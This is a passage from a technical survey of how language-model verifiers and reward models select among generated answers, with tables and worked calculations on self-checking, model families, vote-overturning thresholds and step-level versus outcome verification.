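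A factual gap therefore seems real for facts that a model has only partly learned, but best-of-n may not be able to use it. Testing that would require measuring how often a model accepts its own wrong answers in each regime.

### Harder problems of the same kind

Even within a single task, some problems are much harder to check than others. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this with 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models, with 64 attempts per model.

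Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no steady trend. Models trained to reason at length also accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, though longer reasoning did change how well they caught errors.

Zhou and colleagues found a likely cause in the verifiers' written reasoning. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected right answers that disagreed with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of these false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier that solves the problem again loses much of the advantage of checking over solving.

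Some of the other false rejections may be less serious than they look. The study counted an answer as correct if its final result was right, so it would also count a verifier as wrong for rejecting a lucky guess because of its faulty reasoning. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the correct answers to hard problems, especially multiple-choice ones.

On harder problems, verifiers accept a smaller share of right answers but not consistently a smaller share of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio tends to fall. If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers at every difficulty, but its acceptance of right answers falls from 95% on easy problems to 60% on hard ones, the ratio drops from 3.2 to 2. For a problem that the generator solves 10% of the time, this lowers the precision ceiling from 26% to 18%.

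### Proofs and questions without an answer key

A proof cannot be checked by comparing final answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this case, built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, mostly open-ended. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models in 2025, wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in them. They marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and a solution wrong if any of its steps was wrong.

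The table shows the balanced accuracy of six of the 29 verifiers tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of incorrect items rejected, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Verifier | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
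| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

The weaker verifiers failed because they accepted most of the wrong steps. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and 90% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures are about 97% and 56%. Results on easier material did not reliably predict performance on Hard2Verify. On a measure that penalizes accepting everything, Llama scored 58 out of 100 on an older benchmark for finding the first error, but only 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

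Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking a solution was easier than writing it by having the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own steps. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifiers may not need to be as capable as the best generators.

If a model writes 60% of its steps correctly and then marks every step as correct, 60% of its judgments are right even though it has checked nothing. If the share of correct judgments is higher than the share of correct steps, that means only that the model caught more wrong steps than it rejected right ones. This is useful, but it is a much weaker result than checking being easier than solving.

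More recent models still disagree with expert graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had models grade 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad from 0 to 7. People had inserted errors into the solutions to lose particular marks. The paper measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and counts a three-mark difference nine times as heavily as a one-mark difference.

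Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Every model's agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70 when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached only 0.53, because a grader then has to work out a solution as well as judge one. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers often fail when their own solution is wrong. However, some smaller models agreed with the experts less when they had the reference material, because they could not follow the reference solution.

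*UQ* (2025) developed verifiers for questions that nobody has answered, and which therefore have no reference solution, using 500 difficult questions with known answers. As models became more capable, their accuracy in judging answers rose faster than their accuracy in answering. The verifiers' performance also carried over to a second set of questions. However, accuracy in judging depends on the share of candidate answers that are wrong. If 95% are wrong, a verifier that rejects every answer is 95% accurate but identifies no correct ones.

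Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, avoid this problem by fixing the share of valid solutions a verifier may reject and measuring how many invalid ones still get through. They also change what the model has to check. A whole proof may contain an error anywhere, while a specific objection gives the checker one claim to examine. Their system, OSVerify, works in three steps:

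1. Split the solution in half, and each half in half again. Ask a model to look for errors in the whole solution and in each part.
2. Ask a model 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. Give the solution the score of its most convincing error, and reject it if that score is above a threshold.

In one test on research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120B rated a randomly chosen invalid proof as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time. When judging individual objections instead of whole proofs, it ranked a genuine, serious error above a false or minor one 90% of the time. The higher figure leaves out the work of finding the error, so tests of the full system are more informative.

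The next table shows the share of invalid solutions that the system accepted when it could reject at most 5% of valid ones. "Voting" means asking the model 16 times whether the whole solution is correct.

| Source of solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Research-level proofs | 64% | 42% | 38% |

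OSVerify did better than voting on all three sets, but more than a third of the invalid research proofs still passed. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions they report on, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. In the Putnam set, the valid solutions were official and the invalid ones came from AI models, so the trained checker may have learned partly to recognise writing style rather than validity. Training helped much less on the research proofs.

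Nie and colleagues then ran the system with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, and experts confirmed them. The main results still held after corrections. The system also served as the verifier for an AI system that proved three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, an area connecting number theory and geometry, and experts confirmed the proofs. These cases show that a model can find errors in new mathematics research without an answer key, but not how often it misses them.

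### Models that solve better than they check

Learning to solve problems does not reliably teach a model to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One version practised solving mathematics problems, and the other practised only judging its own solutions. They then tested how accurately each version judged another model's solutions and how well it solved problems on six benchmarks.

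| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training on solving left the smallest model's judgment almost unchanged, made the middle one's worse, and improved the largest one's by about four points. Training on judging improved judgment in all three models, and they solved problems about as well as the versions trained to solve. These models are all small and date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones, but it suggests that a model can be weak at checking because its training included little of it.

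Building a verifier can also require generation, since someone has to write the tests before a program can run them on candidate code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given answer from writing a specification of all the acceptable ones. When language models write the specification, they tend to leave out valid alternatives, so the resulting tests reject correct answers. The paper also cites a study in which models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at recognising which proposed results were correct, the reverse of the usual asymmetry.

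## Does the verifier have to be a different or stronger model?

The generator itself is the easiest verifier to set up because it needs no second model, but it may repeat its mistakes when it checks its own work. A model from another developer may make different mistakes, and a more capable model should make fewer. These advantages are separate, but most experiments change the verifier's developer and capability at the same time.

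### How shared mistakes weaken a verdict

Zhou and colleagues observed that verifiers often solve the problem again and compare answers. Suppose a verifier does only this, and accepts a candidate when the answers match. Suppose also that, on one problem, the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and scattered wrong answers 20% of the time. The table shows how four verifiers would do, assuming they almost never match a scattered answer.

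| Verifier | Finds the right answer | Makes the generator's usual mistake | Share of accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| Equally accurate, different mistakes | 30% | 10% | 64% |
| More accurate, same mistake | 45% | 50% | 35% |
| More accurate, different mistakes | 60% | 10% | 78% |

Here self-checking is slightly worse than picking an answer at random, because the generator tends to approve the answer it already gives most often. The second verifier solves the problem no more often than the generator, yet it more than doubles accuracy because the two models rarely agree on a wrong answer. A more accurate verifier helps much less if it tends to make the same mistake as the generator.

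*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions by using one model as the judge and treating its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because some of their wrong answers matched its own. It tended to overstate accuracy most for models from its own developer or family. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Some questions had as few as three options, so some of the matches must have been coincidence.

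Real verifiers can also read the reasoning, so they can do better than this simple comparison. How much better depends on whether they notice errors they would have made themselves.

### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from models in other families. Their study covered 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks. The main comparison used 21 models with post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoner.

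Being better at solving problems did not help a model improve its own answers. More accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and those of other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues tested whether resemblance was responsible by converting solutions from 12 models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and measuring how close two models' solutions were. The verifier accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the generator's. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship. A second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text, gave the same result across families.

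Post-training widened the difference between checking a model's own answers and checking those of other families. Lu and colleagues compared post-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. The post-trained models solved more problems, especially in the Qwen3 family, and were better at checking other families' answers. But they accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their verifier gain from self-checking fell.

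Part of the pattern for strong models may come from the generator's accuracy rather than its resemblance to the verifier. A strong model checking itself has few errors to remove, while models from other families are weaker on average and leave more. For example, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 12 points if the generator is right 80% of the time, and by 25 points if it is right half the time. This effect matters less for the averages over all models, because each model also serves as a generator in the other two arrangements.

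The study's family labels are also imprecise. It counts its "DeepSeek" models as a separate family from Qwen, but they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own reasoning model. Two models that the study places in different families can therefore share much of their original training.

Other evidence suggests that using a verifier from a different developer does not guarantee different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often language-model judges make the same errors on datasets of human preferences. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one, and more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. The judges compared answers by preference rather than correctness, and the study measured errors shared between judges, not between a generator and its verifier.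 The results are still a reason to measure how much a generator's and verifier's errors overlap instead of inferring it from who developed them. In Hu's comparison of selectors for code, the same-family judge did slightly better than the judge of another family or size.

### Models that already check themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while answering. The researchers found a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 did gain something from checking themselves.

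The explanation is plausible because a model that corrects the mistakes it can recognise before finishing an answer is left mostly with ones it cannot, and it will miss many of those on a second look too. But the evidence is indirect. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, so a search for such phrases does not reliably measure checking. The four families also differ in many other ways, including accuracy. A better test would suppress these checks in one model and measure whether the gain from a separate check returned.

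This result appears to conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gain from self-verification rose with pretraining compute. Lu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues studied older model families, and that older families also gained more in the Lu data. Song and colleagues also tested only base models, before any training to reason at length, and their trend held only for the relative gain, not for the absolute gain, which is closer to verifier gain. The two results could both hold if more pretraining makes a model better at checking, while reasoning training leads it to do much of that checking as it produces its first answer.

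### When self-checking works

The best case for self-verification comes from a much more expensive procedure. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, write 200 solutions to each problem and then choose among them in two stages:

1. The model checks each solution up to 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The average verdict is the solution's score.
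2. If the three highest-scoring solutions are within 5% of one another but give different answers, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. In each comparison it finds where the two solutions diverge and decides which is right at that point. The solution that wins the most pairings is returned.

The table shows the number of problems solved. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and LiveBench is a set of recent problems in mathematics and logic. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a smaller model that cost about a twentieth as much to run.

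| Selector | AIME (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from Pro | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Flash as verifier | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
| Pro checking itself, first stage only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Pro checking itself, both stages | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, so a majority vote would have chosen 1. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks. No wrong answer scored above 76%, and the answer 1 scored 36%. The model could therefore identify a correct solution that it almost never produced.

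The error rates show that these verdicts were informative. In a test on 120 solutions to six AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues combined 20 checks per solution and set the acceptance threshold so that the two error rates were about equal. (The paper swaps the usual names of these rates.) The model then accepted 93% of right solutions and 7% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 13. On harder MATH problems, the ratio was about 5. When the model judged the AIME solutions without rewriting them first, the ratio fell to about 7.

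Self-checking also became more accurate as the pool grew, even though a larger pool gives the verifier more wrong solutions to reject. Zhao and colleagues measured this only on problems for which the pool contained a right answer and that the vote had not already solved. Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in how clearly they are argued, and a larger pool is more likely to include one that is easy to verify.

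The evidence is stronger on some benchmarks than on others. Each figure comes from a single run, and AIME has only 15 problems. Even if self-checking solved the same four AIME problems as the vote and four more, a result that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The gain of 22 problems on LiveBench Reasoning is much more convincing. On MATH, self-checking beat the vote only when it used the pairwise comparisons.

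The full procedure cost about $650 per question at the time, because it makes 10,000 checks of about 13,000 tokens each. Zhao and colleagues cut this to about $200 by dropping weak candidates after ten checks, and to $12 by using Flash as the verifier. Flash still improved on the vote on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, so a verifier weaker than the generator can be useful. But Pro did better as the verifier on all four benchmarks. In this case, using a more capable verifier helped more than using a different model from the generator, though both models belong to the same family.

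These results are consistent with those of Lu and colleagues, who used one check per answer and found that older models benefited somewhat from self-checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro predates the models that reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues expected their method to help those models too but did not test it on them.

Comparing solutions helps because the point where two solutions diverge shows the verifier where to look for an error. Judging one solution at a time doesn't provide this clue, and *$V_1$* (2026) cites evidence that models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions when they judge their own work this way. The paper trains one model both to write solutions and to compare pairs of its own, which made extra computation more useful when the model selected among its answers. Chen and colleagues also trained small Qwen models to judge their own work, and averaging several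 verdicts per solution then chose better answers than a majority vote did. When a model verifies its own work poorly, the cause may therefore be a lack of training more than a lack of independence.

### How much evidence it takes to overturn a vote

A verifier often has to decide whether to replace the majority answer with a less popular one. The majority vote is also evidence, so a verdict favoring the less popular answer has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

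Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, derived a rule for this. Suppose the generator answers four times. Let p(v) be the probability that an answer with v votes is correct, so that its odds are

ρ(v) = p(v)/(1 − p(v))

If the verifier accepts the less popular answer, the challenger, that answer's odds are multiplied by the verifier's likelihood ratio, Λ. The rule is to switch only if this raises them above the majority answer's odds:

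Λ · ρ(challenger) > ρ(majority)

Λ > ρ(majority)/ρ(challenger)

On a development set of GSM8K problems, answers with three votes were correct 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5), and answers with one vote were correct 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.107). A verifier therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32.4, calculated from unrounded values, to overturn a 3–1 split. Answers with two votes were correct 51.1% of the time, so overturning a 2–1–1 split requires a ratio of 9.7. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

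This rule is stricter than it needs to be. Two different answers cannot both be right, so evidence for the challenger is also evidence against the majority answer, but the rule leaves the majority's odds unchanged. If the verifier accepts wrong challengers at the same rate whichever answer is right, Bayes' rule says to switch when

Λ > p(majority)/p(challenger)

For the 3–1 split, this is 77.8/9.7, or 8.0. A verifier with a ratio of 20 would raise the challenger's probability to about 68% and lower the majority's to about 27%, so switching would be right, although the stricter rule forbids it. For a single-vote challenger against a two-vote majority, the requirement falls from 9.7 to 5.3.

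### Changing only the verifier

Agrawal and colleagues then compared two verifiers, using the same candidates, prompt and decision rule for both. The generators were three small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The verifier was either the generator itself or gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 117 billion parameters.

The verifier ran only when the four answers disagreed. It received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. For each solution, it had to name the strategy, quote the facts the strategy relied on, check the conditions for using it, and mark the solution sound or flawed. The system chose the solution marked sound whose answer had the most votes, and kept the majority answer if no solution was marked sound.

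When the generators checked their own solutions on GSM8K, they accepted 57% of the right ones and 37% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Counting a "flawed" verdict on the majority answer as more independent evidence raises the ratio only to 2.3, which is too low to overturn any untied vote under either version of the rule. The stronger model accepted 87% of right solutions and 1.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5, which is high enough to overturn an untied vote under both versions.

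The table shows the share of problems solved. JEEBench contains problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and only the mathematics problems are included here. Agrawal and colleagues used JEEBench while developing their method, so its results are weaker evidence than those from the other two benchmarks.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
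| Generator picks its most consistent answer | 89.3% | 56.8% | 22.0% |
| Generator checks itself, structured form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form judgment | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Oracle | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

On GSM8K, self-checking lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while the stronger verifier raised it by 5.0. Out of 1,170 cases, self-checking corrected 18 majority answers and made 57 correct ones wrong, while the stronger verifier corrected 61 and made two wrong.

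Self-checking often failed because the generator misread the question the same way when checking as when solving. In one problem, Sara earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The generator quoted this condition word for word while checking, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

The free-form judgment in the table was meant as a control. Agrawal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the same candidates but let it reason freely before naming an answer or rejecting them all. This beat their structured method on all three benchmarks and used fewer tokens. The difference was only seven cases on GSM8K but was large on the other two. The structured form made the verifier accept too few correct solutions. On JEEBench it accepted only 25% of them, and the system kept a wrong majority answer in 109 of the 138 cases where a correct candidate was available.

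Agrawal and colleagues did not report how the generators performed as free-form judges, so the format could explain part of the loss from self-checking. The closest comparison is the second row of the table, where the generator freely picks its most consistent answer. Those results differed only slightly from the vote, and the differences were not statistically significant, which suggests that a better format would prevent the harm but improve little on the vote.

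The experiment also cannot show whether the verifier succeeded because it was stronger than the generator or because it was a different model. It had a different developer, far more parameters and reasoning training, and any of these could explain its success.

### Could the stronger model simply answer?

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well gpt-oss-120b, the stronger model, solves the problems alone. A selector can be right only when at least one of the generated answers is right. On the unaltered MATH-500 problems in their test, the small generators' four answers included a right one 70.1% of the time. If the stronger model can solve more than 70.1% of those problems, asking it directly would be more accurate than any method of selecting among the small models' answers.

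How they built the test set suggests that it can. Half of the problems were new versions of benchmark problems with one condition changed. They kept a new version only if gpt-oss-120b and another model both reached the same answer as the model that wrote it, without seeing that answer. For 216 of the 250 MATH-500 problems they started with, the first new version passed. So gpt-oss-120b gave the accepted answer to at least 86% of these first versions, while the best selector scored 66% on the full set. For JEEBench, the figures are at least 78% and 37%. For GSM8K, they are at least 91% and 94%, which leaves the question open.

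This selection of problems also favored the verifier, which had already solved every altered problem in the final set. Agrawal and colleagues therefore reported results on the unaltered problems separately. On those, the free-form judge still beat the vote, by 4.5 points on GSM8K, 9.8 on MATH-500 and 13.2 on JEEBench. So the gain over voting is real, but using the better model to answer the problems may produce a larger one.

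Keeping the small generator may save money. Its four GSM8K answers disagreed in only 26% of cases, so the stronger model was needed only for those. But a developer could also save money by having the stronger model solve those disagreements from scratch. Selection has a clearer advantage when the generator can find answers that the verifier would miss. In the last row of the first table in this section, the verifier solves the problem 60% of the time, but 78% of the candidates it accepts are right.

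Agrawal and colleagues also didn't compare the free-form judge with drawing more samples at equal compute, but this gap seems less serious. The judge added 21% to the tokens used on GSM8K, 49% on MATH-500 and 69% on JEEBench. That is about as many tokens as the generator would use for one, two and three more answers, respectively. The judge's and generator's tokens take roughly comparable compute, because gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters per token. Going from three votes to four added 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on the three benchmarks. At that rate, the extra answers would add less than 3 points on any of them, while the judge added 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7.

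### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

A verifier that is strong enough for one generator may be too weak for a more capable one. Song and colleagues paired different models as generators and verifiers, and found that the generation-verification gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator did. A better generator leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

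Zhou and colleagues measured this second effect on problems for which every generator had written at least one wrong answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer from both, its likelihood ratio would be 3.1 for Llama's answers and 1.2 for Qwen3's. Nearly all of the 15 verifiers showed the same pattern across mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, so the two Qwen models' shared family cannot explain it.

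The likely reason is that weak generators make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger generators are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in solutions by stronger generators.

Filtering answers with a verifier can make a weaker generator nearly as useful as a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. On whole sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

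A stronger verifier is not always worth using either. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank when the generator was strong and when problems were very easy or very hard, because neither verifier helped much in those cases. A more capable verifier helped most consistently on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off near 65% even for the best verifiers.

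### Fixed tests and adjustable scores

Subtler mistakes can also get past a verifier that is not a language model. Iyengar compared 17 generators on HumanEval, using the same published and hidden tests as Stroebl and colleagues. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, 1.5% passed the published tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Because the tests were the same, the difference came from the programs. A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's may fail only on unusual ones that the tests leave out.

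Even so, a larger share of accepted programs can be wrong for a weak model than for a strong one, as Stroebl and colleagues found. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%. With the false positive rates above, 22% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

Reward models behave differently because developers can adjust the score needed for acceptance. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they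 were right or wrong, and the separate thresholds corrected for this.

Zhou and colleagues' verifiers may have been more lenient with strong generators in the same way, since they also accepted slightly more of those generators' right answers. A single yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust, though averaging repeated verdicts would create one. But Iyengar's result for reward models covers only one pair of generators from the same family on one benchmark, and recalibration cannot catch mistakes that a verifier misses at every threshold. A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again, even if the verifier has not changed.

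## Should the verifier judge each step or only the final answer?

Strong generators tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. An outcome verifier, which gives the finished solution a single score, can miss that mistake, so researchers have also built process verifiers, which score each step. A process verifier can help choose among finished solutions, as in best-of-n, or guide generation by removing bad partial solutions before the generator completes them.

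### How developers build each kind

To train an outcome verifier, developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers, label each solution by whether its final answer is right, and train a model to predict the label. The labelling takes almost no work because the answers are known. But a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one.

A process verifier needs a label for every step. These usually come from one of three sources:

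- People read the solution and mark the first wrong step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and published them as PRM800K.
- A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the share of continuations that reach the known answer determines the label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) produced 1.5 million step labels automatically.
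- A language model writes a critique of each step and gives a verdict. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had one model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step, which requires no answer key.

Some steps don't need a learned verifier. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation has allowed input and output types, and a program checks that every step complies with them.

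Both kinds of verifier usually train on the same loss, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. If y is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the predicted probability of being right, then

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

An outcome verifier has one such term per solution, and a process verifier has one per step.

To rank finished solutions, the system has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. It can multiply them, take the lowest, or use the last. Suppose solution A has ten steps that each score 0.95, and solution B has three steps that score 0.98, 0.70 and 0.98. B has the higher product, 0.67 to 0.60, because A has more steps. A has the higher minimum, 0.95 to 0.70, and B has the higher last score. The choice can matter little in practice, though. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that 78.2% of problems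 were solved with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

The method of combining step scores matters more for verifiers trained on continuations, because their scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. A solution to a hard problem might score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 as the difficult parts get done. The last score already accounts for the earlier steps, while multiplying the three scores gives 0.09, which penalizes the solution for how hard the problem looked at the start. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the last score worked best for these verifiers. The product and minimum worked better for verifiers trained on labels from people or a model judge.

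### Why step checks can save so many draws

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the generator gets each one right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. A perfect verifier can be used in three ways:

- If it checks only finished solutions, the generator needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 steps.
- If it stops each attempt at the first wrong step and the generator starts again from the beginning, the average is 2,046 steps.
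- If the generator keeps the right steps and redraws only the wrong one, it needs two draws per step, or 20 in total.

Stopping bad attempts early therefore cuts the work to about a fifth, and keeping correct partial work cuts the remaining work by another factor of about 100. In general, if each of D steps is right with probability q, the generator samples D/q^D steps on average when the verifier checks only finished solutions, and D/q when it checks each step.

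| Chance that a step is right | Step draws, checking finished solutions | Step draws, checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,240 | 20 |
| 80% | 93 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 17 | 10.5 |

When the generator rarely makes mistakes, checking each step saves little computation. It also doesn't make the final answer more accurate here, since a perfect verifier of finished solutions would eventually return a correct answer too.

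In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the comparison in the first row for a generator that writes random binary strings. They also construct a task on which every algorithm without a process verifier needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the generator.

The verifier in their theory accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would make it a valid answer, so it rejects wrong steps and also valid steps that lead to a dead end. On some tasks this is as hard as solving the problem, so the work saved in generating moves into checking. One of their examples is to choose which of D given numbers add up to a target. With a perfect process verifier, a generator could solve it in at most 2D checks, by testing whether to include or leave out each number in turn. But the problem is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no fast program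 can do what this verifier does.

### What happens when step checks are wrong

A real process verifier has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F for each step. If its verdicts are independent, the share of accepted steps that are right is the precision ceiling, qT/(qT + (1 − q)F), and the whole solution is right only if every accepted step is. With q = 50%:

| T and F for each step | Accepted steps that are right | Ten-step solutions that are right | Thirty-step solutions that are right |
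|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% and 5% | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% and 30% | 75% | 6% | 0.02% |

Small errors build up quickly as solutions get longer, but ten weak checks still work better than one. An outcome verifier that accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones would return a correct ten-step solution only 0.3% of the time, compared with 6% for the step-by-step checks in the last row. The 6% figure assumes the ten verdicts are independent, but a verifier that misreads the question would make related mistakes at many steps.

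An exact check of the final answer makes a weak process verifier much more useful. With the error rates in the last row, each guided attempt takes about 17 step draws and succeeds 6% of the time. Getting an answer that passes the final check therefore takes about 18 attempts, or 300 step draws, compared with 10,240 without step checks.

A trained verifier usually gives the same text the same score. If it always rejects a step that every correct solution needs, guided search can never succeed, whereas a verifier that might accept the step on another try would only make the search need more samples. If 5% of necessary steps are always rejected, about 40% of ten-step solutions become unreachable. Sampling whole solutions would still find them, though slowly.

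Guidance also changes how often the system returns each correct answer. Botta and colleagues give the example of binary strings that must contain at least one zero. With two digits, the valid strings are 00, 01 and 10. A random generator with a perfect process verifier returns 10 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, because a string that begins with 1 must end in 0. Sampling whole strings and discarding 11 would return each valid string a third of the time. The difference matters to someone who wants varied test cases, but not to someone who needs only one valid proof.

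### Going back to an earlier step

A system can correct step errors by undoing steps it has already accepted. Botta and colleagues tested a simple version of this by having a model generate test cases for Python functions. When the trained verifier rejected a partial answer, the system erased the last few tokens and replaced them with the generator's most probable ones. This produced more accurate and varied results than the usual methods, with less computation.

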